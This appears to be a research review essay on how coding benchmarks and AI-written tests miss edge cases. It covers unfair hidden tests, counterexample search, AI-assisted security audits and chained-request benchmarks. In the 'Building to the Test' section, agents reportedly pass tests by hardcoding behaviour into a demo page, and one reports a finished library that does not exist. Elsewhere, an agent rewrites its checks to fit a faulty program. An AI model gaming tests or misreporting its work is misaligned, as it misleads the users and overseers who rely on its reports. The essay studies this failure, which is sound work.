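One flagged task, pylint-4661, shows how difficult this is to judge. Someone asked for Pylint to follow a standard for where programs store their data, and named the folder ~/.local/share. The hidden test required a different folder, meant for temporary files. None of the 30 entries passed it, and all 30 passed the edited version. The original test was plainly unfair, but the edited one is too loose, since it would also accept an arbitrary location such as /tmp/pylint.

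In django-12308, the task was to display stored JSON data as valid JSON, and the request suggested a function to call. The hidden tests also include a value that cannot be written as JSON, and they require Django to display it in Python's notation. Solutions that follow the suggestion raise an error on this value. A cautious engineer might have added a fallback, but omitting one is reasonable because a JSON field cannot store such a value.

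Across all 500 tasks, the 30 entries failed 3,838 times. The edited tests would turn 1,331 of these failures (about 35%) into passes. Some of those passes would be undeserved, including any given to a wrong folder in the Pylint task. But Aggarwal and Hu didn't regrade the 87 tasks that only one model flagged, and some of those may also have unfair tests. The entries date from May 2025 to February 2026, so the share may differ for newer models. The result partly supports both sides, because a substantial minority of the recorded failures were probably not the models' fault, but about two-thirds would remain even after generous regrading.

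The models' 31% success rate on flagged tasks is harder to interpret. The agents may have inferred the missing details from existing code, which is the ability SWE-RPG is meant to measure, or they may have guessed or remembered the fix. Aggarwal and Hu propose separating these explanations by asking models to state the missing details with and without access to the project, and by comparing models released at different times. For example, if a model names edit_only without seeing any Django code, it didn't infer the name from the project.

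### Effects on rankings, and OpenAI's interest in them

Defective tests affect some models more than others, so they distort comparisons between models. With Aggarwal and Hu's edited tests, the 30 entries would each gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank, by up to ten places.

Correcting weak tests also changes how agents rank. Dong et al. (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, report that stronger tests on SWE-bench Verified reject 10.8% to 23.2% of an agent's previously passing solutions, with a median of 17.7%. Agents next to each other in the ranking are typically one or two tasks apart, or 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't tied, 8 swapped places after the correction. But the differences between neighbours were too small to be statistically reliable even with the stronger tests, so many of these swaps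 may be noise. The correction was more informative about the leading group of statistically indistinguishable agents, which shrank from 23 to five.

OpenAI audits benchmarks on which its own models compete, and the results can favour it. In Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, the entry that gained most used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and would rise from joint 23rd to joint 14th. The two entries tied for first place, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would fall to third and fourth. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

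This is a reason to want outside checks, but not to dismiss the audits. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified and had publicly recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so by publishing the findings it also admitted its own mistakes. Anyone can check that the pylint-4551 tests import a function that the description never names. Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University found a similar overall defect rate with a different method, although they validated that method using some of OpenAI's earlier reviews.

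### Screening out hidden requirements

Other benchmark designers try to catch these problems before anyone runs the tests. *Relic* (2026) states the principle as "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." If a task calls for a program that reads any valid JSON file, the tests can include an unusual JSON file that the agent has never seen. But the tests can't require the program to read YAML if the task calls for only JSON and CSV.

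Benchmark designers disagree about where a requirement may appear. *RoadmapBench* (2026) requires the instructions to be self-contained, and its reviewers work through 20 questions as if they had no prior knowledge of the project. *GameLogicBench* (2026) also accepts evidence in the code. Its reviewers list every fact that a test depends on, such as a constant or a timing rule, and look for independent evidence for each one in code that the agent can see. Comments in the placeholder code supplied with the task don't count.

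Self-contained instructions leave less room for dispute, but the agent also has less to work out for itself. An agent could score well on such a benchmark and still be poor at finding requirements in a real project.

*FeatureArc* (2026) has a model read the tests and the developers' change, then list the names, constants and error messages that a solution needs. Such a list would have repaired pylint-4551 by telling the agent to write a function called get_annotation. SWE-Bench Pro also gives agents a list of requirements and interfaces, yet Aggarwal and Hu still flagged 35% of its tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) adds a vote and accepts a specification only if three models from different families all find it adequate.

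In *BACKENDFORGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) screened each test individually. In each of their 56 tasks, an agent builds the server side of an application from a written specification and a formal description of the requests it must handle. One model proposes a new test and runs it on a reference solution. If the reference solution fails, a second model checks whether the written material supports the test. For example, a server asked to delete something that doesn't exist might report an error (code 404) or success (code 204). If the specification doesn't state which response to give, the second model rejects any test that requires a particular one. If the second model accepts a test, a third model repairs the reference solution until it passes that test and all the earlier ones.

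This process added 640 tests to an initial 7,250. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 55.4% to 28.6% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 58.9% to 17.9%, which put GPT-5.5 ahead. Models often failed to check inputs, keep users' data separate, or complete tasks with several steps. If the screening worked, the specification supported everything the tests checked, so these failures were the models' errors.

The size of the drop partly reflects how Guo and colleagues chose the tests. They kept a new test only if a reference solution written by a model had failed it, so the new tests concentrate on points that models tend to overlook. A task also counts as solved only if all of its tests pass, about 141 per task, so a server that fails just one test because it leaks one user's data to another gets the same score as a server that doesn't start.

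## Finding an input that breaks a given program

When the specification already determines the correct output, finding an overlooked edge case takes only reasoning and search. The task is to take the specification and a program that looks right and find a counterexample, a valid input for which the program gives a wrong result.

In some rounds on the programming contest site Codeforces, participants can earn points by "hacking" each other's solutions, which means submitting an input that makes one fail.

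### A small case

Suppose a contest problem supplies up to 200,000 whole numbers, each between 1 and 1,000,000,000, and asks how many pairs of them are equal. For [5, 7, 5, 5] the answer is 3. A contestant submits this Java function:

```java
static int equalPairs(int[] numbers) {
    Map<Integer, Integer> seen = new HashMap<>();
    int pairs = 0;
    for (int x : numbers) {
        int earlier = seen.getOrDefault(x, 0);
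        pairs += earlier;              // x forms a pair with each earlier copy
        seen.put(x, earlier + 1);
    }
    return pairs;
}
```

Breaking it takes four steps:

1. Form a hypothesis about the fault. The counting method is sound, but pairs is an int, so a count above about 2.1 billion would overflow, as the sum in binarySearch did.
2. Build an input that respects the constraints. A list of identical numbers has the most pairs, so the best candidate is 200,000 copies of 1. A list of 300,000 would also overflow, but the problem doesn't allow it.
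3. Predict the right output. A list of n equal numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which comes to 19,999,900,000.
4. Run both programs. A correct version, which stores the count in Java's larger long type, returns 19,999,900,000. The submitted function returns −1,474,936,480.

Random testing would probably miss this fault. If a tester draws 200,000 numbers from the full range, the list has only about 20 equal pairs. Drawing from 1 to 10 gives about 2.0 billion pairs, just under the limit. The tester would see a failure only after narrowing the range to 1 through 9, and would have little reason to do that without suspecting an overflow.

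### More tests, lower scores

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* used a tool called EvalPlus to look for inputs that broke programs that had passed HumanEval. For each problem, EvalPlus gave ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests, and ChatGPT wrote about 30 difficult inputs. Ordinary software then made small changes to these, much as ClarifyGPT does, to produce about 1,000 more. For roughly half the problems, hand-written checks filtered out invalid inputs. The reference solution supplied the correct outputs.

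The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. One of the programs that the new tests caught was ChatGPT's function for listing the numbers that two lists share, in ascending order. In simplified form:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))           # a set does not keep the sorted order

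common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2])           # [2, 3], correct
common([6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1])           # [8, 1, 6], wrong
```

On the original tests, the numbers happened to come out of the set in ascending order.

Most of the extra tests were redundant, but GPT-4's score depended on which ones the researchers kept. It scored 86.0% on a set of about 11 tests per problem that exercised the same branches of the reference code as the full suite. It scored 82.9% on a similar number chosen to detect mutants (copies of a correct program with one deliberate fault each). On about 14 tests that had exposed wrong programs from other models, it scored 78.7%, close to its result on the full suite. Models evidently tend to fail on the same inputs, and a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault.

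People had missed edge cases too. The researchers found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 human-written reference solutions. Five of them mishandled inputs such as an empty list, and one was meant to check dates:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the test for days after the 30th applies to every month, and the function rejects 31 December. None of the original tests included that date. An error like this also invalidates the third step of a search for counterexamples, because the output assumed to be correct is wrong.

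### Solving a problem and breaking a solution

EvalPlus tested many programs with one large set of inputs. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, asked models to break one particular program at a time. Their benchmark, REFUTE, has 324 wrong submissions to Codeforces contests, each for a different problem. The model sees the problem and the submission and writes a short program that prints an input. If H is the set of inputs that the problem allows, A the submission and A* a correct solution, then the model succeeds with an input x for which

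x ∈ H and A(x) ≠ A*(x).

Without seeing a correct solution, no model broke more than 9% of the submissions, although Sinha and colleagues estimated that the best model could solve about 48% of the problems. They also had the models write a random input generator and a slow but simple solution, and search for an input on which that solution and the submission gave different outputs. In a variant, the models could use the official solution instead of writing their own.

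| Model | Problems solved (estimate) | Broken, one prompt | Broken, random search | Broken, random search with official solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 8.3% | not given |

The random searches failed largely because the models could not predict the right output. On average, 35% of the searches ended with an input that was not a counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the model's own simple solution was wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 could compare submissions against the official solution, it broke nearly four times as many, a larger share than the estimated share of problems it could solve. But o3-mini improved very little when it only read the official solution, breaking 9.3% of submissions, so it also had trouble working out where the two programs would differ.

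The gap between 48% and 9% is partly due to how Sinha and colleagues built the benchmark. They preferred submissions that had passed many tests before failing, and they removed 58 that a random generator had broken within a minute. If they had kept those 58 and o3-mini had broken them all, its score would be about 23%. They also calculated the 48% from the model's contest rating and the difficulty of the problems, rather than measuring it directly.

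*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) used a broader range of wrong Codeforces submissions and reported higher scores. The best model, Qwen3-32B, broke 43.8% of the submissions with one input each. Two expert contestants averaged 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems.

The experts were much better at using the code. When they wrote a single input from the problem description alone, it broke 56.2% of the wrong submissions, so seeing the code added 37 percentage points. Qwen3-32B broke 50.8% from the description alone, slightly more than it did with the code. The submissions in the two tasks were not identical, so this small difference may not be meaningful, but there is no sign that the code helped Qwen3-32B. It was particularly weak on submissions that were too slow, breaking 21.2% of them, compared with 52.2% of those that gave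 a wrong answer.

These results are old for the field, though *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a paper on disproving mathematical statements, still cited REFUTE's 48% and 9% in October 2026. By then, models had become far better at solving contest problems. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 97.51% of 1,006 problems from Codeforces and LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews. They excluded problems that needed features their verification tool lacked, so this set may be easier than REFUTE's.

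### CodeHacker

Newer models are also better at breaking programs. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches for inputs that break contest submissions. For each problem, the agent first prepares a validator to test whether an input obeys the constraints and a checker to test whether an output is right. Checking outputs takes some care if the problem has several right answers.

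The agent tests the validator with inputs that the validator should reject and unusual ones that it should accept, then fixes any mistakes. In a problem about memory blocks of size 2ᵇ, where b could be from 0 to 29, an existing validator required b to be at least 1, so no test could include a block of size 1. The agent tests and fixes the checker in a similar way. Human experts were needed in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

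To attack a submission, the agent runs it on small inputs to test its suspicions, and uses Python to calculate, for example, whether an intermediate value would overflow. It then produces inputs in three ways:

- Stress tests push the input to its maximum size or give it an extreme shape, such as a network in which every point connects to every other.
- A language model writes a generator aimed at the suspected fault. Because it writes a program and not the data itself, it can produce inputs with 100,000 items or more.
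- A special module attacks programs that compare strings by their hashes, which are short numbers computed from the text. It looks for two different strings with the same hash.

If there are M possible hashes, about 1.18√M random strings give an even chance that two will have the same hash. For a typical 32-bit hash, that is roughly 75,000 strings. Matching the hash of one given string would take billions of attempts. About 0.4% of submissions used such hashes, and the module broke all of them.

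An attack succeeds if the validator accepts the input, the official solution handles it correctly, and the submission gives a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds the time or memory limit. The targets had passed the tests in a public dataset called CodeContests+, but were wrong according to Codeforces. Shi and colleagues also tested the models' own solutions before and after adding the new inputs:

| Model | Submissions broken | Own solutions, old tests | Own solutions, new tests |
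|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.83% | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.40% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.65% | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 23.76% | 61.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 10.00% | 51.0% | 47.5% |

GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved about the same share of problems, but GPT-5-Mini broke many more submissions. Skill at solving problems therefore doesn't fully determine skill at breaking solutions. Reasoning nearly tripled DeepSeek V3.2's success rate.

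The agent's success rates can't be compared directly with REFUTE's, because the submissions are different and the agent had more help. It could also retry after a failed attack, and without retries GPT-5-Mini's rate fell from 51.40% to 46.60%. More importantly, every target was known to be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would find a few wrong programs among many correct ones, or when it should stop looking.

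With the new inputs, the dataset's tests rejected 96.31% of wrong submissions to problems with a single right answer, up from 85.72%. The models' scores fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points, much less than GPT-4's 12-point drop with EvalPlus. The dataset's original tests were already stronger than HumanEval's, which may account for much of the difference.

### Random inputs, fuzzing and inputs written by models

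Fuzzing, an older technique, runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes and other failures. It takes little computation per input and requires no understanding of the program. A language model takes more computation, but it can target a suspected fault and satisfy constraints that random changes would usually break, such as requiring a string to be a palindrome. EvalPlus combines the two by having a model write the starting inputs and software alter them.

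Random search and direct reasoning find partly different faults. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini's random search broke about 6% of the submissions that its other methods had missed, even though its overall success rate was no higher. In CodeHacker, removing the stress tests lowered GPT-5-Mini's success rate only from 51.40% to 50.12%, so the other methods could find nearly everything the stress tests did.

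Combining several methods still leaves some faults undetected. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes tests that the developers of the model of that name built for recent contest problems, using small cases, large random inputs, known mistakes, past hacks and automatic stress testing. The paper reports that the tests passed every correct submission tried but caught only 92.45% of the wrong ones.

Software can now guarantee that generated inputs are valid. Xie and colleagues had a model write input generators and kept only those that a verification tool proved would always produce inputs within the problem's constraints. This completes the second step in the search for a counterexample, but not the third.

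Predicting the right output is harder, at least for weaker models. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano wrote tests for faulty programs with the untested lines marked. Its tests detected 18.2% of the faults on HumanEval and 23.5% on LiveCodeBench. Its inputs made the programs misbehave for about three times as many faults, but in most of those cases the test's expected output was wrong, so the fault went unnoticed. One likely reason is that a model looking at faulty code tends to write down what the code does instead of what it should do.

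### Security flaws in long-used software

The evidence from security audits in 2026 is far more favourable to models. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Both involved unsafe memory handling and could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found one of them in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while auditing PHP's source code. Google's Wiz team independently found both some weeks later, using its own tool along with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

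PHP is decades old and many people have examined its code, so these were edge cases that extensive human review and testing had missed. Calif used only publicly available models and no special tools. It said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model, so the find is evidence of what experts and models can do together. OpenAI had paid for the audit and supplied the model, and it presented the flaws as proof that AI can find such problems before criminals do.

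### Finding one fault and missing none

A model can be good enough to find serious flaws in PHP and still write programs that fail on edge cases. An audit succeeds if any one of many attempts finds a fault. If each attempt has probability q of doing so, and the attempts are independent, then n attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt has only a 1% chance of finding an input that breaks the program, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. A programmer who handles each of m edge cases correctly with probability r writes a correct program with probability rᵐ, which is only 37% when r is 99% and m is 100. These figures are only illustrative, because neither attempts nor mistakes are independent, but the same model could easily do well at auditing programs and badly at writing them.

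Auditors looking for memory faults also have a clearer signal. If an input makes a program crash or read memory it shouldn't, something is wrong, and nobody has to work out the correct output. Many ordinary mistakes give no such signal. Given 100,000 copies of 1, the pair-counting function returns 704,982,704 instead of 4,999,950,000. The program runs normally and the answer looks plausible, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would not report it.

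*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on MBPP solutions, some with a single deliberate fault. The model called 62% of the faulty programs faulty and 71% of the correct ones correct. At those rates, if it reviewed 1,000 programs of which 100 were faulty, it would flag 62 faulty programs and 261 correct ones, so about four in five warnings would be false. An auditor can ask for a counterexample with each warning, run it, and discard the warning if that input doesn't break the program. This check would not catch the 38 faulty programs that the model called correct.

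One version of the method in *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) uses a bounded model checker, a tool that searches for a run that violates the specification while limiting how many times each loop can repeat. Such a run shows that the program is wrong, but if the checker finds none, the method gives no verdict, because a failure might need more repetitions than the limit allows.

Programmers, whether people or models, can't abstain in this way, because their code has to do something on every input. In *Doc2Harness* (2026), 19 models worked from documentation to build the software that surrounds a coding agent. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 53.05% of 328 tests, and its lead over the next model came mainly from rules about boundary cases. The models averaged 43.7% on tests of permissions, which control what the agent may do.

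Auditors don't find everything either. In its account of the PHP flaws, Calif cautioned that simple prompts are not yet enough for any model to find every bug. Within days, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reported a related flaw that needs "a very unlikely combination" of settings. On November 19, PHP's developers released fixes for seven more critical flaws, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). One of the seven was in the October repair, which had not fully closed the hole.

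## Writing tests from a specification and judging finished work

An agent that writes software has to judge when its own code has no faults left, whereas an auditor can stop after finding one. In an existing project, the agent can run tests other people wrote. If it is rewriting an existing program, it can compare its version with the original. New software has neither existing tests nor an original, so the agent has to derive its checks from the specification by choosing inputs and working out the right output for each.

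These checks matter because an agent usually reports that it has finished once its own tests pass. A mistake that the tests miss stays in the code, and later work builds on it. A popular remedy for code that fails on edge cases is to have the model write tests and repair the code until it passes them. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) note in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* that it is unclear why this helps. The improvement may come from the faults the tests expose, from rereading the specification to write the tests, or from the extra attempts at the code.

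### Test suites for whole applications

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write a complete test suite from a specification alone, without seeing the program. The benchmark has 165 open-source command-line applications written in Rust, Go, C or C++, and the median specification is about 5,600 words long.

To measure the strength of a suite, they made mutants of each application. A test detects a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite detects. Each mutant violates a single requirement. Building them took four steps:

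1. An agent wrote a specification that describes every behaviour covered by an existing reference suite.
2. For each section of the specification, software picked six reference tests as targets. For each target, an agent changed the program so that it violated one requirement and failed that test.
3. The researchers kept the three best candidates per section, preferring those that few other tests detected, and an agent narrowed the faults further where necessary.
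4. They dropped any mutant that its target test missed or that more than 20% of the other tests detected.

This left an average of 74 mutants per application. The median reference suite has 679 tests, but only one test detects the fault in 73% of the mutants.

A mutant this narrow could be unfair. An early mutant of hostctl, a tool that manages lists of domain names, failed only if the three domains were exactly site1.test, site2.test and site3.test, which the agent had copied from the target test. Nobody could guess those names from the specification. Egashira and colleagues therefore instructed the agent to change the program's logic, and the resulting mutant drops all but the first of any three domains.

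They also repaired the specifications. Agents wrote programs and test suites from each draft, and another agent corrected the draft whenever its text caused a failure. This cycle continued until the text accounted for fewer than 5% of the failing tests. Missing information, which caused much of the trouble in earlier experiments, therefore has little effect on these results.

| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own program | Cost of the suite |
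|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

A test is valid if the original program passes it. The fourth column comes from a separate experiment in which the same models wrote the application from the same specification.

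Weaker models often failed to break contest programs because they predicted the wrong output. The stronger models here seldom made that mistake, and well over 90% of their tests were valid. Their weakness was in choosing what to test. Egashira and colleagues confirmed this by letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program to look up the right output for any input. Its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

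One of the missed mutants belongs to ast-grep, a tool that searches code for patterns. According to its specification, the run command accepts several paths. The mutant ignores the second one. In simplified form, the two models' tests ran these commands:

```
ast-grep run --pattern PATTERN a.js          # GPT-5.6 Sol: the mutant passes
ast-grep run --pattern PATTERN a.js b.js     # Claude Opus 5: no matches from b.js
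```

GPT-5.6 Sol's test is correct and runs the right command, but a single path can't reveal the fault. Egashira and colleagues often found that the agents tested the main function but left out edge cases and combinations of inputs.

The agents missed mutants partly because they stopped early. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain and took 8 minutes on average, although it had six hours. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5%, and the cost from $0.45 to $2.40 per application. But writing too few tests can't explain all the misses, because Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contain and still missed 44.5% of the mutants. The combined suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash detected only 59% of the mutants, so the models mostly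 overlook the same requirements.

Claude Opus 5's tests missed nearly half of the mutants, but they might miss a smaller share of the bugs in ordinary software, because many real bugs break several things at once and are easier to detect. The benchmark also has no human baseline. The reference suites detect every mutant only because Egashira and colleagues built the mutants around them, and an experienced tester working from the same text might also score well below 100%.

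But real specifications are much less complete. On 30 applications with extensive official documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.5% when given the benchmark's specification and 4.0% when given the documentation.

### What the assertions check

A test can use the right input and still miss a fault because it checks too little of the output. For example, ast-grep can generate a script for Elvish, a command-line shell, but one of its mutants produces a script for Zsh, a different shell, instead. Claude Opus 5's test requested an Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned the application's commands, so the mutant passed.

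Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for weak assertions in real projects. They collected 86,156 additions and changes to test files, which five coding agents had submitted to 2,807 open-source projects, and sorted them automatically by the strongest kind of check in the new lines. For the duplicate-removing function, the main categories would look like this:

```python
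remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4])                            # no assertion
assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) is not None         # weak
assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 2, 3, 4]     # strong
```

The first line fails only if the function crashes. The second also fails if the function returns nothing, but it would still pass if the function returned the original list with its duplicates. By this classification, 80.2% of the changes contained no assertion or only weak ones.

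That figure overstates the problem, because a change to an existing test file may leave strong assertions elsewhere in the file untouched. New files are a fairer measure, and 18% of those written by OpenAI's Codex and 67% of those written by Claude Code contained strong assertions. The data end in July 2025, well before the current models, and the study has no comparison with tests written by people. It also classifies assertions only by their form, so a "strong" test can still be wrong, as the one above would be if the person wanted every repeated number removed.

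An assertion can also check too much, as the overly strict benchmark tests did. If the specification doesn't state an order, comparing the result with [1, 2, 3, 4] rejects some correct programs. An agent that can see one working program may copy details such as the order into its tests.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. Each task gives the agent one requirement and a program that implements it. The agent writes inputs and general checks that should work on any input. The researchers then ran the checks on the original program, a version that violates the requirement, and versions that satisfy it but differ from the original in other ways. A set of checks counts as faithful if it rejects only the violating version.

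| Agent | Violation detected | A satisfying program rejected | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

Some of the rejections in the third column are less serious than they look. Each satisfying version violates a neighbouring requirement, so a check that rejects one has detected a real fault, though not the one it was meant to test for. Rejecting the original program is a clearer mistake. On a sample of 100 tasks, the rate of these rejections ranged from zero for GLM-5.3 to 15% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

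Zhong and colleagues then repeated those 100 tasks but showed the agents the violating program instead of the original, still telling them to follow the specification and not the code. Claude Opus 5's detection rate fell from 66% to 33%. When its checks rejected the program, it usually concluded that the checks were wrong and changed them. GPT-5.6 Sol usually concluded that the program was wrong, and its detection rate fell only from 83% to 78%. But its checks also rejected the correct original, which it hadn't seen, on 29% of tasks, up from 4%.

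Zhong and colleagues found that poor checks caused more failures than poor choices of input, which seems to contradict *TestSuiteBench*. The difference probably comes from the tasks. An agent with one requirement to cover can usually find an input that matters but has difficulty stating the requirement exactly, while an agent with 23 sections of requirements skips many of them. Agents that can see the code may also be tempted to rely on it, which wasn't possible in *TestSuiteBench*.

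### When strong tests come with the task

If agents write weak tests, one solution is to supply strong ones. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, describe how this can go wrong. They had GitHub's Copilot agent rebuild a data table in Angular, a framework for web interfaces. The specification was a working version of the same table in React, another framework, so the agent could answer any question about the table's behaviour by reading or running the original. They also told the agent to produce a reusable library, meaning components that other programmers could build into their own pages, rather than just a demonstration.

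The researchers ran the task 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agents had no tests. In the other 12, they could run 222 behavioural tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. The tests operated a demonstration page, because a table's behaviour is visible only when something displays the table.

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. The unit tests they wrote themselves didn't cover the table's interactive behaviour. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser and decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic."

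With the tests, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222. The twelfth never ran the tests and scored 161. But in seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, some or all of the four parts that the researchers examined (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) worked only because the agent had written them directly into the demonstration page. The difference looks roughly like this:

```typescript
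// requested: the page uses the library
this.rows = this.library.sort(this.rows, column);

// delivered: the page sorts for itself, and the library is unused or missing
this.rows = [...this.rows].sort((a, b) => compare(a[column], b[column]));
```

To check whether a page used its library, Ma and colleagues disabled the relevant part of the library and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run where the page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed. One GPT-5.5 run put everything into a single 1,758-line file with no library, yet its final message reported a finished component library.

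The agents reproduced the table's behaviour almost perfectly, so they can't have misunderstood it. They also had the requirement for a library in writing, but neither the tests nor, in those seven runs, the agents checked whether it was met.

The sample is small, with one task, two models and three runs for each combination of model and instructions. Five of the seven runs used GPT-5.5, so the rate for other models could be very different. The comparison with the runs that had no tests is also weaker than it looks, because none of those six agents built a demonstration page. They had nowhere else to put the behaviour, and the researchers wrote pages that called the libraries. The experiment shows that work can get a near-perfect test score while a deliverable is missing, but not how often this happens.

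### Twenty requests in a row

A missed mistake does more harm if later work depends on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* measures this with 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers made. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, working on the code left from the previous request. After each submission, hidden tests check the new behaviour and everything that earlier requests established, but the agent never sees the results. A silent miss is work that the agent submits as finished but that fails hidden tests.

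Ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but 51% of chains of requests. A chain counts as complete if the final project passes all the tests, even if the agent broke something and repaired it later. Only 39% of chains had no failure at any point.

| Model | Chains completed | Chains with no failure at any point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% |
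| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% |

Most of the drop comes from compounding, which also makes a program with many edge cases hard to get entirely right. If an agent fails 4.6% of requests, the chance that it completes 20 without a failure is 0.954²⁰, or about 39%. The measured failure rates ranged from 3% to 6%. At those two rates, 54% and 29% of chains would have no failures, which is close to the results for the best and worst models. An agent that gets 19 out of 20 requests right may seem reliable, but it will probably make at least one mistake in a day's work.

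This calculation treats all requests as equally hard, but some requests stop most models. On their first attempts, all ten agents completed the same 16% of chains, and all ten failed another 16%. If failures were independent, fewer than one chain would fall into either group.

Agents seldom recover from their mistakes. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. Often the agent had broken its own earlier work. In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol had to change a feature it had added for an earlier request. It looked through the project's history for behaviour it should preserve, found that the feature was "only just added in the latest commit," and concluded that nobody could depend on it yet. It redesigned the feature, and two of the earlier request's tests then failed.

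Some of the failures come from the benchmark's tests. One model examined all 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts, and a second model reran the code in doubtful cases. This review attributed 795 of the failures (17%) to tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. Removing that share from the 4.6% failure rate would raise the proportion of chains with no failures from 39% to about 46%. These labels are rough, since two model judges chose the same cause for only 55% of a sample, but the correction would have to be far larger to change the overall result.

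### Whether the author or the missing check is to blame

Agents might do badly on chains because their code is harder to build on than people's. To test this, the researchers gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one where the developers had written all the earlier changes and one where the agent had written them, retrying until it passed the hidden tests or reached a limit. Across eleven models, the success rate on the next request was on average only one percentage point lower with the agent's code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points.

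This comparison covers only work that the agent eventually got right, so it leaves out some of the hardest requests. Depending on the model, 9 to 22 of the 140 projects are missing from it entirely. But agents' code that had passed the tests was nearly as good to build on as the developers' own.

Code with a silent miss in it was much worse. The next request's own tests failed 18 percentage points more often, on average, than after verified work. Some of that increase could arise because difficult requests tend to come together. For three models, the researchers therefore gave the same requests to the same agent again, this time starting from the developers' correct code:

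| Model | Failures after verified work | Failures after a silent miss | Same requests, from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
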